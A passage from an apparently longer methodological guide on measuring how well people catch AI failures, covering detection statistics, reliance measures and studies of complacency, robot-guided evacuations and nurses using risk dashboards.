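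Perfect scores also cause trouble, because z is infinite for rates of 0% and 100%. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of wrong outputs and the number of right ones, before calculating the rates. With this correction, a pharmacist who caught all 20 errors and raised 9 false alarms would have a d′ of 3.60. If she had caught all the errors in a test with only five, it would be 3.00. So d′ depends partly on how many failures the testers planted when scores are near the top of the scale.

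AI advice can change a person's criterion without visibly affecting accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some saw a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people without AI, so they needed less evidence to say that a theme was present. People who could use AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. With 20 puzzles per person, the experiment may have been too small to detect modest differences in sensitivity.

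A hit in Benk and Miller's experiment is a theme that someone correctly finds, so the lower criterion doesn't mean that people flagged more AI errors. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a hit when a person follows correct advice. Comparing d′ or c across studies therefore requires checking these definitions first.

### How long people take to notice

Catching a failure is useful only if it happens in time. Suppose an AI system steers a search drone toward a power line that is missing from its map. Ten operators face this planted failure, each in a separate run that ends after two minutes. Six notice it, after 8, 12, 15, 22, 40 and 75 seconds. One operator's simulator crashes after 30 seconds, before she has noticed it. The other three still haven't noticed it when their runs end.

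The six who noticed the problem took 29 seconds on average, but this average excludes the three who never noticed. If the two slowest had also missed it, the average would have fallen to 14 seconds, and the display would have looked better because fewer people saw the problem. Entering 120 seconds for those three would also be wrong, since nobody knows how long they would have needed.

Statisticians call such times censored, meaning that the true time is later than the last observation. A survival curve can include them. Each time someone notices the failure, the tester calculates what share of the people who were still in the run and unaware just before that moment remain unaware, then multiplies that share by the curve's previous value.

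| Seconds since the error became visible | Unaware and still in the run just before | Notice now | Estimated share still unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 12 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 22 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 75 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

The operator whose simulator crashed is counted only until 30 seconds, so five people remain at 40 seconds. One of them notices the failure then, which reduces the share still unaware from 60% to 60% × 4/5 = 48%. The median time to notice is 40 seconds because that is when this share first falls below half. If an operator must act within a minute to save the drone, the most useful figure is the 52% who noticed within that minute.

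The method assumes that people who drop out would have done about as well as those who stay. This is reasonable when a random system crash ends the session, but not when an operator quits because she feels overwhelmed. Testers should count a collision as a miss rather than as censoring. If the drone hits the line after 60 seconds, the operator can no longer notice the failure in time.

Testers also have to decide when to start timing detection. It seems fairest to start when the evidence first appears on a display the operator can see, and to report separately how long the system took to show it. When operators watch a continuous process, testers usually have to report false alarms per hour, because the operators don't make a countable number of correct acceptances.

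### From noticing to recovering

Time to notice is only part of the response, because an operator also has to work out what is wrong, act on it and get the situation back under control. In this invented record, one operator does these things in an order the tester might not expect.

| Stage | What the tester records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First remark or action that shows suspicion | 22 seconds: "Where is that one going?" |
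| Intervening | First action that could prevent the harm | 27 seconds: takes manual control |
| Diagnosing | Correct account of what is wrong | 41 seconds: says the map lacks the power line |
| Recovering | Drone on a safe course and the other drones under supervision | 58 seconds |

She took control before she knew the cause, which was sensible because a collision was approaching. The diagnosis still matters because the other drones use the same map.

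Asking reviewers what is wrong with each output they flag is a simple way to separate noticing a failure from diagnosing it. A pharmacist who flags a summary with a wrong dose only because a name is misspelled scores a hit, but she would have missed the same dose if the name had been spelled correctly. Chen and colleagues call a catch a "right-reason hit" when the reviewer names the requirement that was actually broken. The language models they tested did this in 98% of their catches.

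Testers also need to define when recovery ends. If they stopped timing when the operator first touched the controls, they would underestimate the out-of-the-loop recovery time that the National Academies describe, because she might still overcorrect, or neglect the other three drones while she saves one.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for finding out why a response failed. They describe human oversight as a loop in which people monitor an AI system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer collects cues, such as an odd output or a mismatch with another source, until the evidence justifies stepping in. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, had proposed the same approach for both inaccurate and unfair outputs, although testers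 of unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

In the 2026 framework, an overseer can monitor successfully only if the relevant cues are available in time and she detects and correctly interprets them. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable action has to exist. A tester can check these conditions after each miss. For example, more training would not have helped the operator if the missing power line appeared nowhere on her screens, nor would a larger warning have helped if she saw the line but needed a supervisor's permission to take control.

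Gaube and colleagues also distinguish between people who oversee single outputs, people who watch a system's performance over time, and people who enforce rules and contracts. This distinction affects whose detection rate a failure should count toward. Drift, for example, should count toward the rate of the person who reads the monthly totals, not the nurse's. The researchers applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that each of two overseers might leave the responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but experiments would have to test whether overseers then catch more errors.

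### What counts as a good decision

Every measure so far requires someone to say which outputs and decisions were right. Testers can compare a decision with a known answer, with the judgment of experts, or with what happened afterward.

Failure detection is best measured against a known correct answer, which planted failures provide. Recorded cases often come with an answer key too, but even a few mistakes in the key can spoil the test. Suppose that an AI system is right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and that the key is wrong on 5% of cases, unrelated to the AI's errors. Scored against this key, the AI will appear wrong on 95 cases where it really is wrong and on 45 where it is right. Almost a third of these 140 apparent failures are mistakes in the key, so an operator who judged every case correctly would appear to catch only 68% of the failures.

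Many decisions, such as whether to evacuate a village, have no answer key, so testers ask experts to judge them. But experts disagree. Stanislaw and Todorov recount that radiologists in the 1940s sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, partly because some needed less evidence than others to call it abnormal. A panel of several experts reduces this problem, but its members may share a blind spot. They may also judge a decision more harshly if they know it ended badly, or more kindly if they have seen that the AI recommended it, so it helps to hide the outcome and the AI's recommendation from them.

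People ultimately care about outcomes, and Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But a single decision is hard to judge by its outcome, which depends heavily on luck. A reckless drone flight can still find a survivor. Decisions also change the outcomes that testers use to judge them. If a nurse doubts a low risk score and gets a patient antibiotics early, the patient may never become seriously ill, and the score will then look correct in the record. Some outcomes are only substitutes for what testers want to measure. In one dataset that Berger and colleagues use, people predict whether an offender will be arrested again, which depends on the police as well as the offender.

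### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

A human-AI team can become worse at catching AI failures even while people get a larger share of decisions right. That share is the obvious summary once a standard is in place, but it can hide this decline.

Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 scans and gets 900 right. Doctors working alone get 80% right, both on the scans the AI reads correctly and on those it gets wrong. With the AI's advice, they get 95% right when the AI is right and 40% right when it is wrong.

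| | AI right (900 scans) | AI wrong (100 scans) | All 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 720 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 800 (80%) |
| Doctors with AI | 855 (95%) | 40 (40%) | 895 (89.5%) |

With the AI, the doctors' overall accuracy rises from 80% to 89.5%. But on the scans that the AI gets wrong, their accuracy halves, from 80 correct answers without the AI to 40 with it. Their accuracy on these scans shows whether they work as a safeguard.

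Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm the errors do. The doctors gain 135 right answers and lose 40, so the benefit disappears if each lost answer does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as each gained answer prevents. This could happen if the AI tends to fail on rare and dangerous diseases. The benefit would also disappear if the AI's accuracy fell to about 73% and the doctors kept following it to the same extent, as with the drifting risk model on the ward.

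Berger and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. They reanalyzed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI systems were right in 77% of cases. The researchers compared ordinary AI advice with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and a second person breaks ties. This arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall and 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, it was 11.9 points less accurate. A buyer who looked only at the average would choose the arrangement that lets more AI errors through. (The researchers worked out these results by combining recorded judgments, so they don't show how people would behave if they knew that someone else would break the tie.)

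### Relying on the right advice

Split accuracy measures how often people end up right, but a doctor may be right because she followed the AI or because she ignored it. Reliance measures track how she responds to the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Over-reliance means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

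Simpler measures show how much people rely on a system, but not whether relying on it was a good idea. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) includes the agreement fraction, which is the share of final decisions that match the AI's, and the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes her answer to the AI's. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far people move toward the advice. Someone who first estimates 40, hears 60 and settles on 55 has moved three-quarters of the way.

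Testers ask for a decision before showing the AI's advice and for a final decision afterward. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible results when either the first decision or the advice is right and the other is wrong.

| First decision | AI advice | Person keeps her decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

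Two rates summarize the table. Relative AI reliance is the share of bottom-row cases in which the person switches, and relative self-reliance is the share of top-row cases in which the person doesn't. Suppose a doctor disagrees with the AI on 100 scans, and the AI is right on 70 of them. She switches on 42 of the 70 and on 6 of the other 30. Her relative AI reliance is 42/70, or 60%, and her relative self-reliance is 24/30, or 80%. A colleague who switches on 34 of the 70 and 14 of the 30 has the same switch fraction, 48%, but his rates are 49% and 53%, which on average is barely better than the 50% he could expect from tossing a coin.

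*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. This ratio can be misleadingly high for people who hardly use the AI, so it's safer to report both rates. For example, someone who follows 2% of right advice and 0.5% of wrong advice scores 4, while someone who follows 90% and 30% scores 3.

In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people who initially disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where the AI was right. When the AI was wrong and their own answer was correct, they kept their answer in 80% of cases. If following right advice counts as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm, these averages give a d′ of about 0.4, so people mostly stayed with their first answer and could hardly tell good advice from bad.

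The two rates leave out every case in which the person and the AI agree at first, including those in which both are wrong, so they can't show that over-reliance is rare. A nurse who thinks a patient is fine and then sees a low risk score has no disagreement to resolve, and many silent failures go undetected this way. Asking for a first decision also changes the task, because people may feel committed to an answer they have already given. On a real ward, the score is usually on the screen before the nurse has decided.

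### What the person and the AI could achieve together

A team shows complementarity when it does better than either member alone. The doctors with AI fall just short of this, getting 895 scans right while the AI alone gets 900.

Testers can also estimate how much there was to gain. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the opportunity as the share of all cases on which the person is right and the AI is wrong. The risk is the share on which the person is wrong and the AI is right. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would achieve

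best possible accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

and would beat the better of the two by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. Nobody can choose this well in practice, but the figure sets a ceiling.

| | Opportunity | Risk | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, compared with the AI | 8% | 18% | 98% |
| Doctors with AI advice, compared with the AI | 4% | 4.5% | 94% |

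The advice made the doctors more accurate, but it also made their answers more like the AI's, so they add less to what the AI already provides. In a study of 416 raters, Shi and colleagues likewise found that one kind of assistance raised overall accuracy while people corrected fewer of the AI's errors. If a hospital wants a second opinion to catch AI failures, it may do better to collect the doctor's answer before she sees the AI's, and to focus on deciding which to believe when they differ.

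### How sure the operator is

One way to decide whom to believe is to ask people how sure they are. This works only if their confidence is informative, which it can be in two ways.

An operator is well calibrated if her confidence matches her accuracy, so that she is right on about 80% of the decisions she calls 80% certain. A simple check, which *Knowing About Knowing* uses, is to ask her how many answers she thinks she got right and subtract the actual number. If she says 18 out of 20 but got 14, she overestimated herself by four.

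Well-calibrated confidence may not help to find errors. Suppose that one operator says she is 80% sure of each of 100 decisions and gets 80 right. She is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor can't tell which 20 to recheck. A second operator also gets 80 right, but he says he is 95% sure of each correct decision and 85% sure of each error. He is overconfident by 13 points on average, yet a supervisor who rechecks every decision below 90% will find all his errors. The area under the ROC curve, computed from confidence instead of suspicion, measures how well confidence separates correct decisions from errors. It is 0.5 for the first operator and 1 for the second.

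Testers should measure calibration separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, as they do with accuracy. If the doctors who read scans with AI advice said they were 90% sure of every answer, their confidence would nearly match their overall accuracy of 89.5%. But on the scans that the AI got wrong, they would still be 90% sure while being right only 40% of the time.

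## Laboratory experiments with simulated control tasks

The easiest way to introduce AI failures is to build a small simulation of the job and decide in advance when the AI will fail. Much of what researchers believe about complacency comes from such experiments.

### The usual design

Volunteers spend an hour or two on a simplified control task, such as flying an aircraft on a screen or running a small simulated process plant. They usually have several jobs at once, and an automated aid does one of them. At set moments the aid fails, for example by leaving a faulty gauge uncorrected, and software records whether and how quickly each volunteer responds. The experimenter assigns people to groups at random and changes one thing between groups, so a difference in their responses too large to be chance probably comes from that change.

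Experimenters commonly vary how reliable the aid is, how much of the job it takes over, how much explanation it provides and how busy the volunteers are. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for example, had 120 non-pilots watch for automation malfunctions in a simulated flight, and varied both the automation's reliability and whether the volunteers received 30 or 60 minutes of training. In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) also looked at how complicated the system was to monitor.

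The "AI" in these experiments often involves no machine learning. It may be a short program that follows a schedule, or a hidden person may play the machine, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz technique. Scripting lets researchers show every participant the same mistake at the same moment, whereas a real model might fail at different moments for different people. *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes such a study of conversations with a humanoid robot. According to Srugim's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, an Israeli news report, a hidden operator worked from a fixed script. Two groups heard the same words, including the mistakes, but one group's robot gestured and nodded while the other's hardly moved. The researchers could therefore attribute any difference in the groups' reactions to the movements.

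Simulation also lets experimenters use an AI that gives useless advice. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes experiments in which people controlled a simulated armed drone and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The researchers warned them that the advice could be wrong. It was in fact random, so following it could not help, yet about two-thirds of the people let a robot change their minds. With a real target-recognition system, the researchers would have found it much harder to distinguish undue influence from sensible use of evidence.

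A scripted AI can fail only in ways the experimenter thought of. Experiments that use one show how people respond to a given failure, but not how often a real system would produce it.

Experimenters also need to know how well people perform without AI. In *Human Autonomy Teaming and AI Metacognition in Maritime Threat Assessment*, Schulze, Gallant and colleagues (2026) tested a ship surveillance task before adding an AI system to it. Thirty-five people, most of them students, classified 30 vessels in each 12-minute scenario by counting warning signs. Up to two signs meant friendly, three or four meant uncertain, and five or more meant suspect, so every vessel had a known correct answer. Workload and situation awareness didn't differ significantly between scenarios, but average accuracy in the three main ones ranged from 77% to 85%. If everyone had used the AI in the easiest scenario, the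 researchers could have mistaken this difference for a benefit of the AI, so they rotated the order.

They also excluded four people with unusually low results as outliers. That may be reasonable for comparing scenarios, but a test of failure detection should include such people, because they may be the ones who lose track of what the AI is doing.

### The 1993 complacency experiment

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested an old worry in aviation that crews stop watching automation that works well. Volunteers performed an early version of the NASA flying tasks used in Smith and colleagues' study of physiological signals. They steered a marker with a joystick and kept fuel tanks at the right level, while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected any faults. When the automation missed a fault, no alarm sounded,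 so the volunteer had to notice it on the gauge and correct it by hand.

Sixteen engine faults occurred every ten minutes. In the constant-reliability condition, the automation corrected either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%) of them throughout. In the variable-reliability condition, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability caught about a third of the faults it missed, compared with about four-fifths for people using automation with variable reliability. Average reliability can't explain this difference, because the variable system corrected about 72% of faults overall, midway between the two constant systems. People seem to have had less reason to keep checking a system whose reliability didn't change.

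In a second experiment, volunteers had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. So the gauges were easy enough to read, and people in the first experiment missed failures because they also had other work. A nurse with twelve patients has other work too, so a hospital that tests whether she can spot wrong risk scores in a quiet room with nothing else to do will probably overestimate how many she catches on the ward.

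Parasuraman and his coauthors called the result complacency, which implies that people checked too little. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate how much checking would have been right. Their model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between the tasks, and they found that the division with the lowest penalty was the same whatever the automation's reliability.

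Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. People using automation with constant, high reliability divided their attention less efficiently than others, but they became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson argue that this doesn't fit complacency. If growing trust had made people careless, their monitoring should have got worse.

Their conclusion depends on whether the model accounts for the time spent looking and the value of a late catch. If every failure has to be caught within ten seconds, an operator must look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, whether two failures occur or seven. But if each look takes time from other work and a late catch still has some value, the operator should check a more reliable system less often. The missed failures are a solid finding in either case.

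### First failures and rare failures

People in a laboratory get far more practice at catching automation failures than people at work. Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiment failed twice in ten minutes, or 12 times an hour. A nurse whose dashboard silently fails on one of her patients each month would take a year to encounter that many failures.

One consequence is the first-failure effect, in which people handle the first failure of a trusted system worse than later ones. To study that first failure, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had people diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an aid that was right several times in a row. Then, without warning, the aid either gave wrong advice or disappeared. In both cases people did worse than a group who had never had an aid, and wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more than missing advice did.

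That experiment shows how badly people can handle a first failure, but not whether they would handle a second one better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, provide some evidence on this. They taught 24 people to run a similar simulated plant and let some of them experience failures of the aid during training. Those who did later checked more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice, although they still didn't check everything. So a volunteer who has experienced a planted failure no longer represents people who haven't.

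Studying first failures takes many participants, because each person has only one. If the true detection rate is about 50%, a tester needs about 96 people to estimate it to within plus or minus ten percentage points. With 24 people, the margin is about 20 points. Giving each of them 20 failures would produce 480 observations, but only 24 would be first failures. At the least, testers should report results for the first failure separately.

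The other consequence is the prevalence problem, which is that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. This persists even after people know that a system can fail. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

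The experiment involved no AI, and searching a picture isn't the same as supervising a machine. But the targets were no harder to see when they were rare, and testers face the same problem when they plant failures, since rarity alone may make people miss them. Someone who catches 93% of wrong doses when half the summaries are wrong might catch far fewer when one in a thousand is wrong, and nobody knows how far the detection rate keeps falling as errors become rarer. A long run without failures makes a test more like real work, but it requires paying many people to watch a system that is working correctly.

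### More automation, better routine, worse failures

Experiments also differ in how much of the job the automation does. A drone system might mark power lines on a map, warn that a route crosses one, propose a new route or fly the new route itself. Researchers say a system has a higher degree of automation when it takes over later steps in this sequence or does more of any one step without the operator.

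*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments on the effects of higher degrees of automation. With more automation, routine performance clearly improved, and workload fell, though less consistently. But people with more automation had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went from analyzing information to selecting an action. That seems plausible, because an operator has to understand the situation to choose a route but may not have to understand it to approve one.

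Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the system fails and how serious the consequences are. In this hypothetical comparison, both systems fail on the same share of flights.

| | System that warns | System that chooses and flies the route |
|---|---|---|
| Normal flights on which the drone misses part of its search area | 5% | 1% |
| AI failures that end in the loss of the drone | 20% | 60% |

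If a lost drone were no worse than a missed area, the second system would be better unless it failed on more than about 9% of flights. If a lost drone were 100 times as bad, that limit would fall to about 0.1%. A test without failures would always favor the second system.

Studies with nuclear control room crews have since challenged this trade-off, so a buyer shouldn't assume it holds for experienced professionals. Even where it does, the pooled result shows only the direction of the effect, and a hospital can't use it to estimate how many more errors a particular product would let through.

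### Getting to know an AI teammate

If people miss errors because they don't understand the system, a proper introduction to it might help. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of introducing the system in an experiment with 60 people at a university. Each person flew one aircraft on a screen while a rule-based program, the agent, flew another. Together they had four minutes to search a map for targets and identify the weapons of hostile ones, which meant flying within range of those weapons.

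Twenty people first read a six-page description of the agent, twenty practiced a round with it, and twenty learned only how to give it commands. All three groups then played four rounds. Average scores hardly differed, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practiced, and 1,275 for those who had learned only the commands.

The groups did play differently. Readers and people who had practiced were quicker to send the agent after weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the agent throughout, which was safe but ruled out the highest scores. People who had practiced were more willing to let the agent set its own priorities, but they reported more effort and frustration. Seven of the 60 participants supervised the agent so closely that they neglected their own aircraft.

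These results do not show that people understood the agent well. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do next, the two prepared groups averaged about 1.85 correct answers and the third group averaged 1.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If every question offered two choices, as the published example does, guessing would also average 1.50.

Situation awareness was similar in all three groups, but the test may have been unable to detect a difference. The simulation stopped every minute for questions about details such as the positions and health of the two aircraft, so people could learn what to memorize. The questions also mainly tested perception, while an introduction to the agent seems more likely to help people predict its actions.

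Because the researchers didn't introduce failures, the experiment shows how people learn to use a working agent but not whether they would notice a faulty one. A description of the agent could help them notice, because odd behavior is hard to recognize without knowing what is normal. It could also make them trust the agent too much. Repeating the experiment with an agent that begins to ignore some targets in the last round would test both possibilities.

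### Following a robot that has already failed

The first-failure effect suggests that people become more careful after seeing a system fail, but experiments with robots show that they may not do so when the situation changes.

*In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room at the Georgia Institute of Technology. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway through which the volunteers had come in. Paul Robinette, who ran the study, told R&D World that 37 of the 42 people followed the robot, two waited beside it and three used the marked exit.

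The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had performed badly, as people had in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency. The smoke and time pressure may therefore have changed the result, which is a serious problem for predicting behavior in emergencies from calm laboratory tasks. Still, following the robot was defensible, because the volunteers could reasonably have supposed that an emergency robot would lead them to a better way out.

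In a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*, Colin Holbrook, Tyler Marghetis and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, made the robot's mistakes more visible. In virtual reality, 298 students toured a building with a robot that lost its way twice and admitted it. Then a fire or a shooting began. For the fire, the researchers added the smell of smoke and the warmth of a heater. According to *За роботом хоть в огонь*, a Russian news report in Подмосковье сегодня, 59% of the students who received dangerous directions followed them. The figure was 69% for a humanlike robot that gestured and 46% to 49% for less humanlike ones. Whether students followed the robot was related more to how much they liked it than to how intelligent they thought it was.

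When the robot switched off, participants looked for safety on their own, which suggests that they understood the danger and could respond to it. Some of those who followed the robot may have missed its error, while others may have noticed it and followed anyway because the experimenter had given them the robot as a guide. Asking them where they thought the fire was, just before they chose a direction, would have helped to separate these explanations. A tester would also want to know the false-alarm rate, which here is the share of people who refuse to follow a robot that leads them the right way.

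In calmer conditions, mistakes do reduce a robot's influence. The robot in Ayaz and colleagues' study behaved well for two sessions, then began interrupting people and making illogical suggestions. Trust fell whether or not the robot was expressive, and Srugim reports that the expressive version lost more than half its influence on people's decisions. That robot kept making mistakes in the same kind of conversation, whereas people in the evacuation experiments saw mistakes during a tour and then had to decide whether those mistakes mattered in a fire. Earlier failures may make people wary only of similar failures.

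Results from virtual reality may not carry over to physical settings, because people may treat a robot differently in each. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, chose virtual reality because physical evacuations are difficult and costly to stage, and planned to compare the two. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants described a virtual robot as a collaborator but played down the autonomy of a physical one. A larger share of people followed the robot in the real building at Georgia Tech than in virtual reality, contrary to what those descriptions might suggest, but the two evacuation experiments differed in too many other ways for their figures to settle the matter.

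### Students and short sessions

Most of these volunteers were students, and few had ever done the job the task imitates. Bowers and colleagues accepted only people with experience of video games, and Ayaz and colleagues studied only young men. A student who misses a faulty gauge may not know what a healthy engine looks like. An experienced engineer would know, but she might also have seen the automation work correctly thousands of times. We can't tell from a study of students whether her experience would make her better or worse at catching the failure.

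Volunteers also have little at stake. They can't lose a license or harm a patient, and they don't have to explain to a senior colleague why they overruled the AI.

Short sessions can miss the effect. In a 1993 experiment, the difference between constant and variable reliability took about 20 minutes to appear, while the four rounds in Bowers and colleagues' experiment lasted 16 minutes in total. Even an afternoon in the laboratory can't reproduce six months of night shifts with the same dashboard, in which a nurse may stop opening charts or a model may slowly drift.

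Differences between groups in these experiments are more useful than the detection rates themselves. The detection rate measured with students is a poor guide to how many failures nurses would catch. But if students catch twice as many failures with one display as with another, the better display has a fair chance of also helping on a ward, although it would still have to be tested with professionals.

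## Experiments with professionals on recorded cases

Hospitals have records of thousands of patients with known outcomes. Testers can show these records to doctors and nurses, along with AI advice that is right on some cases and wrong on others, and see how the advice changes their judgments. This puts no patient at risk, and the participants usually know the work far better than students at a simulated control panel.

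### Arranging the cases

In a crossover experiment, each participant judges the same cases with and without AI advice. Comparing people with themselves removes the effect of differences in skill, but they may remember their earlier answers. Researchers therefore leave a gap, called a washout period, between the two sessions. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, left six weeks between two readings of the same mammograms. The radiologists worked without AI first, so anything else that changed in those six weeks could have affected the comparison. Testers can avoid this problem by dividing both the cases and the participants in two.

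| | First session | Second session, after the washout |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Set A with AI, set B without | Set A without AI, set B with |
| Group 2 | Set A without AI, set B with | Set A with AI, set B without |

A radiologist may forget a mammogram within six weeks, but she will probably remember that the AI made a mistake, so her later readings no longer show how she would handle a first failure. In a between-group experiment, nothing carries over between conditions because each participant works under only one. However, if people's scores with and without AI have a correlation of 0.5, a between-group experiment needs four times as many people as a crossover for the same precision.

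Researchers can also ask for a judgment immediately before and after the advice, as they do to measure reliance. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this in *AI adoption by human experts* with 372 Danish primary care physicians, who read short descriptions of patients with a possible urinary tract infection.

Testers have to search the records for cases that the model got wrong, or plant wrong advice, because a random sample may contain too few errors. If a model is wrong about 2% of patients, for example, a random sample of 50 records will contain about one of its errors. Real errors show how the product actually fails. With planted errors, testers can show half the participants right advice and the other half wrong advice on the same case, so the difficulty of the case can't explain a difference between the two groups.

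These experiments also need cases where the AI is mediocre. A predicted risk of 50% for a patient who is about to collapse isn't plainly wrong, but it may make a worried nurse wait.

### Joint Activity Testing

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo, David Woods and their colleagues at Ohio State University developed Joint Activity Testing around this range of cases in 2020. Testers measure how well people and a machine perform together as the challenge increases. The university's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes how they plot the results in a "joint performance graph", which shows where performance collapses.

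Suppose a hospital compares two dashboards and records the share of patients that nurses judge correctly.

| Quality of the AI's prediction | Nurses alone | With dashboard A | With dashboard B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 95% | 88% |
| Mediocre | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| Poor | 80% | 45% | 70% |

If 80% of predictions on the ward are strong, 15% mediocre and 5% poor, nurses would judge 91% of patients correctly overall with dashboard A and 86% with dashboard B. But a graph of accuracy against prediction quality would show that accuracy with A drops steeply as predictions get worse. Knowing this risk, the hospital might still choose A if poor predictions are really that rare.

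Most of the laboratory's projects have involved 20 to 30 people. For a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. They describe it in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant judged ten past intensive-care cases in a simulated remote-monitoring job, using a display of the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four versions of the display:

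- no AI assistance
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants then rated their concern for the patient from 1 to 10 (0 to 10 in the university's account). They did well if they gave higher ratings to patients who turned out to be emergencies and lower ratings to the others. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse.

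According to the caption of the researchers' chart, these percentages are changes in concern relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a difference of three points. If a misleading prediction lowers their rating of an emergency patient from 7 to 4, the drop is 100% of that difference, and they are no more worried about her than about a typical stable patient. A 120% drop would lower her rating to 3.4. The percentages don't mean that nurses made twice as many mistakes, and they don't show how many nurses would have failed to call a doctor.

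The AI and the nurses had different strengths, which should have helped the team. Nurses working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, but they got those cases wrong when shown its misleading predictions. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The annotations might have had more influence if the prediction had been less prominent, so the result doesn't show that every kind of explanation for an AI prediction would be ineffective.

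Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the nurses weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. Their follow-on analyses suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. Asking participants to rate each prediction as well as each patient would test this more directly.

The 462 participants were enough to estimate the average response to these ten patients precisely. But no more than a few of the ten can have had the most misleading predictions, so another set of patients might have produced a much smaller or larger loss. There were also too few licensed nurses to show whether qualified staff respond differently from students.

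The researchers warn that a hospital that finds such a weakness should not rely on correcting the model on the cases where it failed, because no test finds every failure and a correction can create new ones. They want testers to concentrate on whether people can recognize and recover from errors that nobody anticipated. They also admit that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm alone.

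### Wrong suggestions to radiologists

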